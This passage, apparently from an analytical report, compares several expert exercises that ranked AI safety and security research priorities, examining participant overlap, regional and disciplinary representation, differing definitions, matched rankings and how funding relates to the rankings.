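The other 85% may still consider technical research important, because the question was about additional resources. One respondent said they had answered a similar question, on categories of risk, mainly according to what seemed most neglected, and others may have done the same here. Technical work already has more money and staff than advocacy, so people who consider it most important could reasonably leave it out. Someone who had spent a career in a laboratory might also have answered differently from someone who runs an organisation and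 often talks to officials.

Critics of the poll objected to how the group had formed. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, then given them memos by prominent members of the same circle before asking for their opinions. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes had determined which memos became prominent, and that many attendees had considered these questions long before. Both can be right, because people who have thought about a subject together for years may arrive at an event with similar views before reading any memos.

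### Experts against forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about politics and economics. They seldom know much about AI, but unlike most AI experts, they have a forecasting record that others can check.

Karger and colleagues brought AI specialists and superforecasters together in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Participants had four months and financial incentives to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much. The tournament was a harder test than a Delphi study, where the organisers pass on comments but do not reward anyone for changing a colleague's mind.

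The difference matters for research priorities even though nobody in the tournament ranked research areas. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points under the specialists' estimate of 3%, and by 0.038 points under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Someone who trusts the specialists should value the programme about eight times as highly as someone who trusts the superforecasters, and the second person might prefer to spend the money on reducing pandemic risk.

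Estimates of nearer-term risks show a similar gap, though different definitions explain part of it. The MIT panel gave most risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates from forecasting tournaments for the same year range from 0.01% to 0.35%. But the tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, while the MIT study set it at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Nobody has asked a panel of superforecasters to make estimates using the MIT definitions, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

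The superforecasters' main advantage is their record, but on AI that record has become much less impressive. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. For example, the median specialist expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

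These results count against the view that forecasters should replace experts on questions about AI. They are less informative about danger, because a person can be right that models will soon solve hard mathematical problems and wrong that they will escape human control. A few years of fast progress also make anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look accurate, and the same people might have done worst in a period of stagnation.

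One way to avoid choosing a single group is to ask several groups the same questions and publish their answers separately, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, collected forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Think-tank researchers therefore made up more than a third of the experts, and the average expert forecast would be different if LEAP had recruited more engineers instead.

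### People who took part more than once

Readers can use published names to check how far the main exercises relied on the same people. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists 113 people, including its committee and writers. At least 35 of them (31%) are also on the list for the 2026 edition. This overlap is natural for a revised text, but it means the second edition is partly the first group's opinion a year later.

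Participants overlap much less across different exercises. Fourteen people appear both on a Singapore list and among the named participants of the MIT study.

| Singapore edition | Also named in the MIT study |
|---|---|
| Both | Fazl Barez, Stephen Casper, Kwan Yee Ng, Brian Tse |
| 2025 only | Xiaojian Li, Nicolas Moës, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rongwu Xu |
| 2026 only | Jonathan Barry, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray, Supheakmungkol Sarin, Lisa Soder, Madhulika Srikumar |

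A fifteenth person, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, contributed to the first Singapore edition and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. No name appears in all three exercises.

The true number is probably higher. Gekker and colleagues did not name the 14 people at their workshop, whose scores determined much of the ranking. At least 35 of the 272 members of the MIT panel also stayed anonymous. Respondents to the IAPS survey were anonymous too, so they cannot be counted.

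Counting participants also treats very different roles as equal. Casper was one of three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore text and could influence every page, but he was only one of 272 participants in the MIT study. Tse sat on the steering committee in Singapore. If either man's views made the two results more similar, it would have been mainly through the drafting in Singapore.

The exercises overlap more in employers than in individual participants. RAND, which ran the security project with Irregular, had one staff member at the first Singapore meeting and another who co-wrote the MIT study. IAPS, which ran the 2025 survey, had one staff member involved in the second Singapore edition and one in the MIT study. Three people from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, co-wrote the MIT study, and four worked on the 2026 Singapore text. Colleagues read each other's drafts and discuss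 the same papers, so they are likely to agree more often than strangers would. They also disagree, and a large institute like RAND employs people with many different views.

### Who is thinly represented

The MIT panel included people from 37 countries, but only a few from most of them. Of those who gave their region, only 17 were in Asia, where more than half of the world's population lives, and two were in Africa. Statistical weighting could not fix this. If each region counted in proportion to its population, the two respondents in Africa would determine nearly a fifth of the result.

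The Singapore meetings represented Asia better, partly because they were held there and because the organisers put Chinese scientists on the committee. US government policy was one of the security project's main subjects, and a workshop in Beijing would probably not have ranked an American deterrence strategy first. A national panel is sensible for some topics, as long as nobody presents the result as the world's opinion.

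Women made up 26% of the MIT panel, and 5% of the members who named a type of employer worked in government. The small share from government is a weakness because participants gave governments much of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. Officials might have known which of those responsibilities a ministry could carry out.

Respondents' disciplines also affect the answer, because researchers tend to value the methods they know. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) compares technical, governance and sociotechnical researchers in AI safety and ethics. The sociotechnical researchers, who study how AI systems and society affect each other, did more research with human participants than the other two groups and wanted to do more of it. When survey participants judged how to investigate particular AI risks, the sociotechnical researchers preferred methods that involve people, such as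 interviews and experiments, to those that do not.

All three groups nevertheless thought research with human participants was more valuable than their current practice suggested. So a panel of computer scientists would not necessarily dismiss such work, but it might rank it lower, or the organisers might never include it as an option. The IAPS survey could not have tested this because its taxonomy left out social research.

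The MIT panel considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable to harm, but nobody could join it as a member of either group, so these groups had almost no say. One panel member complained that the list of groups did not clearly separate a bank that uses AI from the person it refuses a loan. The definitions did include people affected by AI decisions, so the comment may reflect a misreading. Someone refused a loan this way might have known how hard it is to get an explanation or correct a mistake, which few of the experts would have learned from their own work.

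### The case for asking only specialists

Some questions require specialist knowledge. A person who has never heard of scalable oversight, or knows only the name, cannot estimate what $10 million would achieve in that area, and Field's results suggest that this describes more than half of machine-learning researchers. Averaging the answers does not remove mistakes that most uninformed people share, such as confusing robots in films with the systems that companies sell.

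Restricting a panel to specialists biases it in a way that their extra knowledge does not correct. People choose their specialism, and those who think AI might destroy humanity are more likely to go into AI safety than those who think the idea is nonsense. Specialists therefore agree that the danger is serious partly because people who already believed this were more likely to join the field. This does not show that they are wrong, since doctors who specialise in a disease also tend to think it matters, and it usually does. But a survey of specialists cannot settle whether their field deserves more money than another.

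Narrower specialisms have the same problem on a smaller scale, as in the IAPS survey, where many people rated research like their own. Having everyone rate everything would avoid this, but many of the ratings would be guesses. A compromise is to have all respondents rate a few of the same items outside their specialism, so that organisers can see which groups rate generously and which rate harshly.

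Organisers could also divide the questions between groups. Engineers could judge whether $10 million would bring measurable progress on confidential computing, and hospital managers could judge how bad it would be if attackers stole patients' records or shut down a ward. The organisers could then combine the two scores, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each, and publish the scores separately for readers who would weight them differently.

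## Comparing the results

The organisers of the main exercises asked about different things, so their results would differ even if the same people had answered every time. The table compares the *Singapore Consensus* with the IAPS survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the MIT study by Saeri and colleagues, and the security agenda by Gekker and colleagues.

| | Singapore Consensus | IAPS survey | MIT Delphi study | AI Security Priorities |
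|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Research topics | 105 research areas | 24 risks | 68 projects |
| Criterion | Broad agreement among contributors | Importance multiplied by tractability | Severity and chance of catastrophe | Importance and, separately, cost-effectiveness |
| Budget | None | $10 million | None | None, but experts scored effort |
| Time horizon | None | Two years | Five years, to late 2030 | None |
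| Scope | Technical safety of general-purpose AI | Technical work on or around a model, mainly language models | Harms of all kinds, including social ones | Overlap of AI and cybersecurity, including policy |
| Fieldwork | April 2025 and May 2026 | December 2024 to March 2025 | September to November 2025 | Before publication in July 2026 |
| Form of result | Unranked list, with a note on urgent topics | Ranking of 76 areas | Scores for each risk | Two top tens |

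Two teams can use the same word to mean different things. "Important" meant likely to reduce severe harm in the IAPS survey, but likely to advance AI security at the security workshop. The threshold for "severe" also differs. A loss of $5 billion is severe on the MIT scale but below the IAPS threshold.

### Why a correlation would mislead

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if one list is the reverse of the other. The 24 MIT risks and the 76 ranked IAPS areas have no items in common, so their rankings can't be correlated until someone decides which area would help with which risk. Better tests for dangerous abilities might help against weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned systems, while the risk from competition between companies has no obvious matching research area.

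A severe risk can also be a poor target for research. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 10% chance. A research programme could remove a hundredth of the first risk or a tenth of the second. The first option would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and the second by 1 point, so a funder should prefer research on the smaller risk.

The IAPS survey and the security agenda are more alike, since experts in both rated things that people could do. Three of the agenda's ten most important areas have a fairly close counterpart in the survey: confidential computing (4th), a tamper-proof hardware module for model parameters (8th) and formal verification (9th). The counterparts' mean importance scores in the survey were 4.57, 4.50 and 3.82. Both put the three in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1.

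But this assumes that the hardware module corresponds to the survey's "weight security and key management". The module fits "tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing" about as well, and matching it to that area, which scored 3.57, lowers the correlation to 0.5. Two random orderings of three items agree perfectly one time in six, so the result would depend mostly on luck and on who did the matching.

The third pair is doubtful as well. The IAPS area on formal verification covers mathematical proofs about AI models, for example that small changes to an input cannot cause unsafe behaviour. Gekker and colleagues mean proofs about the software and networks around a model, for example that one AI agent cannot pass data to another. An expert could rate the first kind 2 and the second kind 5 without contradicting themselves.

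### Matching the items by hand

A table of matched items at least shows the reader each decision. The one below pairs items by their descriptions and not by their names. The Singapore column refers to the 2026 edition, and the IAPS ranks come from the survey's full table of results. (In their discussion, O'Brien and colleagues place two areas slightly differently, with the detection of latent capabilities 7th instead of 6th and evaluation methodology 12th instead of 14th.)

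| Topic | Singapore Consensus | IAPS survey, rank out of 76 | MIT Delphi study | AI Security Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Listed without rank | 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 6th | Not a risk, but dangerous capabilities are among the five most severe risks | Partly covered by threat models for AI that attacks its own infrastructure (5th for cost-effectiveness) |
| Monitoring of agents | Listed without rank | 4th | Absent | Part of the risk management framework for agents (10th for importance, 4th for cost-effectiveness) |
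| Multi-agent risks | Listed without rank | 7th, 8th, 11th, 16th, 17th and 18th | One of the 24 risks, outside the top five | No area of its own |
| Interpretability | Listed without rank | Seven areas, from 13th to 60th | Lack of transparency is one of the 24 risks, outside the top five | Absent |
| Protection of model weights (parameters) | No section of its own | 31st | Part of security vulnerabilities, outside the top five | Hardware module 8th for importance |
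| Confidential computing | No section of its own | 23rd | Absent | 4th for importance |
| Open-weight safety | Listed, and one of three problems singled out as critical | No area of its own; related areas 38th, 62nd and 67th | Absent | Absent |
| Societal resilience | One of four main areas | Out of scope | Absent | Partly covered by information sharing (2nd for importance, 6th for cost-effectiveness) and incident response (3rd for cost-effectiveness) |
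| Learning theory | No section of its own | 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th | Absent | Absent |

"Absent" means different things in different columns. Confidential computing could not appear in the MIT study, because it is a remedy and the panel rated dangers. O'Brien and colleagues excluded societal resilience before anyone could rate it. Interpretability may have been among the 68 security projects and scored too low, or nobody may have proposed it. None of these absences shows that a group of experts considered the topic and rejected it.

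Agent monitoring does well in every source whose scope includes it. It came 4th in the IAPS survey, and the security agenda's framework for agents would have organisations track an agent's actions and reduce its privileges when it crosses a set limit. A separate area on permissions for agents ranked 3rd for importance.

People who favour monitoring may still want different systems. IAPS respondents pointed out that tools for watching AI agents resemble tools for watching people, and they suggested funding monitoring that governments do not directly control. Gekker and colleagues want governments and AI companies to exchange more information about threats and incidents. The two proposals are compatible, but a funder would have to decide who can see the records.

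The results on multi-agent risks are less consistent. A handful of IAPS raters gave high scores to all six multi-agent areas. In the MIT study, where 109 experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, the topic did not rank among the five most severe. These results could both be right, since a danger may be moderate in size and inexpensive to research. Gekker and colleagues did not give the topic its own area, but they warn that an attacker who takes over one agent in a team may be able to influence the others.

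Only the IAPS survey covers learning theory. The topic ranked low, which fits the raters' preference for practical work over theory that O'Brien and colleagues describe. But the top-ranked area includes formalising how new abilities emerge as models grow, and the 12th covers the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models. Both are arguably basic science. The raters may have objected mainly to theory with no clear connection to a severe accident.

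### Confidential computing

This item is the easiest to match because both teams describe nearly the same hardware for keeping a model and its data secret while the model runs. The IAPS version also includes stripping down the software around the model and checking for tampering while it runs.

Experts in both exercises considered it important. It ranked 4th out of 68 at the security workshop and tied for 7th out of 76 in the IAPS survey. In the IAPS tractability ratings, however, it tied for 46th. O'Brien and colleagues use it as an example of work that is "critical but not tractable at small scale". That description is stronger than the ratings justify. The mean tractability rating of 3.43 lies between "neutral" and "agree", so the seven raters leaned slightly towards thinking that $10 million would bring measurable progress.

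The security experts were not asked about tractability, but their results also count against a small new project. In the cost-effectiveness formula, the figure for effort and existing work is less than 4 for the resource hub, but must be about 2,100 for confidential computing (1,700 to 2,850, allowing for rounding).

The reasons may differ, though. An IAPS rater might have given a low score because $10 million pays for little chip design. The low security score may have more to do with how much work already exists. Gekker and colleagues cite a technical guide by the chip maker Nvidia on confidential computing with its H100 processors, and a 2025 paper on design principles by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

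The two exercises therefore don't contradict each other, since the technology can be important, expensive and already under way at the same time. A foundation with $10 million could pay independent researchers to attack the existing products and publish the weaknesses they find. A government or a large cloud company could go further by refusing to buy chips that lack the feature.

The criterion explains much of the remaining difference between the two lists. If we rank the IAPS areas by importance alone, the top ten looks much more like the security agenda. Five areas drop out, including tests of hacking ability and the detection of latent capabilities. Three of the five that replace them are about protecting models: access control, confidential computing and supply chain integrity.

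### Severe risks with little technical research to match

Power centralisation and false information are both among the MIT panel's five most severe risks. Power centralisation means that AI concentrates money and influence in the hands of whoever controls the best systems. False information, in the panel's definition, is what AI systems spread by mistake. (Deliberate disinformation is a separate risk.)

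The technical lists mostly left out power concentration from the start, so their difference from the MIT results doesn't necessarily show disagreement about it. The Singapore drafters and the IAPS team both set policy aside. The IAPS list did include one area on mitigating power concentration, but too few people rated it for O'Brien and colleagues to rank it. The security agenda deals with attackers, so it doesn't cover a company that becomes too powerful without any attack.

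Saeri and colleagues think that technical safeguards in a model cannot solve power centralisation. They trace it to market structure and the distribution of benefits, and look to competition policy, labour protections and governance instead. One panel member made a similar point, writing that the companies that build AI are often in the best position to collect its benefits, which is hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone". If that is right, it is reasonable for the technical agendas to include little on power centralisation, but a funder who reads only those agendas will miss one of the panel's main worries.

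The remedies can also conflict. IAPS gives open-source contributions as an example of work against power concentration, because a model that anyone can download does not depend on one company. The 2026 Singapore drafters, however, count downloadable models among their three critical problems. Security measures could also concentrate power. If only the richest companies can afford tamper-proof hardware and background checks for staff, requiring them may keep out smaller competitors. An expert who ranks only security projects has no reason to consider this effect.

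False information is a different case, because engineers can do something about it. The IAPS list includes training models to look things up in verified sources. Raters considered this one of the more tractable areas, with a mean of 3.75, but gave it only 2.60 for importance, and it came 66th. The IAPS definition of importance may explain the low importance score. An AI system that misleads millions of people about an election does serious damage, but it might not meet the IAPS threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion in costs. On the MIT scale, it could still count as severe or even catastrophic, because experts there also considered harm to democracy and public trust.

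The same gap affects two other MIT risks: environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Both kept a chance of catastrophe above 10% with pragmatic mitigations, but neither has its own area in the IAPS taxonomy or among the security agenda's 18 areas. Of the five risks that stayed above 10%, only dangerous capabilities and the combined risk of weapons and cyberattacks correspond closely to ranked technical work.

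### Documents that several exercises share

Some agreement between the lists comes from common sources. For example, both the IAPS team and the first Singapore drafters used the 2024 paper by Anwar and colleagues, so a topic from that paper may appear on both lists only because both teams read it.

The IAPS ratings are better evidence of expert support than the contents of the IAPS list. Respondents could give any area a 1, regardless of who had included it, and theory was rated poorly even though it was in the taxonomy. The Singapore lists have no ratings, so a topic's inclusion is almost the only sign of support, and drafters can copy topics from an earlier document. Agreement between the two exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two sets of ratings would be.

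O'Brien and colleagues also drew on a 2024 paper by Reuel, Bucknall and others on open problems in technical AI governance, and on a market report about products that test or secure AI. Reuel and Bucknall later sat on the MIT panel. This is a weaker connection than a shared taxonomy, because two people among 272 could hardly shift the MIT averages and the panel judged risks from a different list.

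That list, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, drew on earlier frameworks. (Saeri and colleagues report 74 frameworks in the paper and 43 in the supplement, where they cite a 2024 version.) A danger that earlier writers had overlooked was unlikely to get a category. O'Brien and colleagues do not name the repository among the sources for their taxonomy, and the security list began with interviews. So the MIT panel and the IAPS raters were at least answering from different lists when both treated dangerous capabilities as a leading concern.

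The International AI Safety Report could also make results look alike, because the Singapore drafters built on it and Saeri and colleagues cite it at the start of their introduction. But the report appeared after the IAPS team had designed its survey, so it could not have shaped the survey's taxonomy. The first *Singapore Consensus* appeared after the last IAPS response. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as further reading, which might make the three seem more interdependent than they are.

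In security, the IAPS survey and the later agenda share a source. Work on protecting model parameters, led by Sella Nevo of RAND, is an example for three IAPS areas: weight security, access control and data centre security. Respondents did not see the examples, but the IAPS team invited each example paper's first author to take part, which should have included Nevo. Nevo later became one of the two senior authors of the security agenda, which cites the same line of work. The survey was anonymous, so nobody outside the team can tell whether Nevo answered. Each area had only four to seven raters, so one person's answer could noticeably affect its results.

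O'Brien and colleagues also write that their result on dangerous-capability evaluations corroborates the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. It supports the earlier finding only partly, because that survey was about what AI companies should do. A person can think every company should run such tests without thinking that research on the tests should come first.

### Telling real disagreements from apparent ones

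Many apparent contradictions between the lists come from differences in what the words mean. For example, the MIT panel's "lack of transparency" refers to systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The IAPS area ranked 16th also has "transparency" in its name, but it covers what AI agents reveal to one another. The proper match is the area named just "transparency", which ranked 29th.

Differences in date are harder to correct for. Between the last IAPS response and the second Singapore meeting, tests of dangerous abilities went from giving early warning of future risks to something closer to measuring current ones. According to the 2026 Singapore document, several developers' tests could no longer rule out a high risk of misuse for biological weapons, and some could not rule it out for cyberattacks either.

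This affects how useful more testing is. When a test might show that a model is harmless, the result can settle whether to release it. Once tests repeatedly fail to rule out danger, a funder may do more good by helping hospitals and power companies patch their software. The Singapore note for policymakers recommends both harder tests and faster patching. If the IAPS raters had answered a year later, they might have ranked cyber evaluations lower than 5th, or higher because the danger had grown.

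The disagreement about removing dangerous abilities from models looks more real. The Singapore note lists two such methods among the most urgent directions for open-weight models. One filters dangerous material out of the training data, and the other makes a finished model "unlearn" it in a way that users cannot easily reverse. IAPS raters were less enthusiastic about similar work.

| Related IAPS area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
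|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing and filtering training data | 38th | 4.00 (4) | 3.50 (4) |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 62nd | 3.60 (5) | 2.80 (5) |
| Targeted changes to a model's behaviour, including unlearning | 67th | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) |

The brackets contain the number of raters. The published variance implies that none of the five who rated limiting harmful abilities answered "neutral" on tractability. At least two agreed that $10 million would bring progress, and at least two disagreed. So the topic was already disputed in early 2025, which the unranked Singapore list doesn't show. The later research may have settled the dispute, or the Singapore participants may have been readier to accept the idea because open-weight models had become more capable and few other safeguards still work after such models are released. To find out, someone would have to ask both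 groups the same question today.

The two exercises agree more on interpretability than their different formats would suggest. IAPS raters ranked testing interpretability methods 13th and studying a model's internal parts in detail 60th. The 2026 Singapore drafters' doubts were also about detailed study of internal parts. Both results suggest that researchers should check whether interpretability methods work before producing many more, though neither shows how widely experts share that view.

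### Priorities, papers and money

A ranking is useful if it leads people to fund or study something they would otherwise have neglected. O'Brien and colleagues hoped theirs would do this. Their report could not record what funders did afterwards, but it describes money that was already available.

Four promising areas are discussed in detail because experts had ranked them highly or rated them often. Funders were already supporting work in or close to all four.

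- **Predicting new abilities:** The research institute Epoch AI had money from Coefficient Giving and from the investor Jaan Tallinn.
- **Monitoring agents:** Redwood Research's related work on controlling AI systems had support from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.
- **Evaluation methodology:** The $25 million in grants for testing agents on realistic tasks came from Coefficient Giving.
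- **Detecting latent capabilities:** A $40 million call for proposals, which closed in April 2025, included two closely related topics among its 21.

All this came before the survey was published in May 2025, so the ranking cannot have caused any of it. An area can also have funders and still be short of money, since an even split of the $40 million would have given each of the 21 topics only about $1.9 million, less than a fifth of the sum that respondents had in mind.

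The grants may even have influenced the ranking. Coefficient Giving and another funder, Schmidt Futures, supported a study of tasks on which larger models do worse. The IAPS team used that study as an example for the area that later ranked first, so the study's first author should have received an invitation. A grant can thus lead to a paper that qualifies its author as an expert, who can then recommend more of the same research. The experts may still be right, since a sensible funder would also have picked promising topics. But this possible influence makes the match between the ranking and the grants poor evidence that either is correct.

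Of the four groups of organisers, only Gekker and colleagues accounted for existing work in their result. They counted projects rather than money or papers, so a team of three and a programme with a hundred engineers would each count as one effort if both were large enough to include. Using dollar figures instead could change the order considerably.

For published research, O'Brien and colleagues point to Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), an earlier IAPS review of technical safety papers from AI companies. Such a review could serve as a baseline. A later count using the same categories would show whether companies had moved towards the areas experts ranked highly.

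A before-and-after comparison of funding is not enough to show that a survey's ranking influenced funders. Suppose grants for the top-ranked area rise from $10 million to $20 million in the two years after publication. If total funding for AI safety also doubled, the ranking probably made no difference. If funding for areas that narrowly missed the top ten stayed the same, the ranking may have had an effect. A grant announcement that named the survey as a reason would be more direct evidence, although funders sometimes cite a list to justify a choice they have already made.

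Funders can also influence the lists in person. Tallinn, one of Epoch AI's backers, contributed to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*. If his later grants match that document, he may have based them on what he learned in Singapore, or he may have told the drafters what he already wanted to fund.
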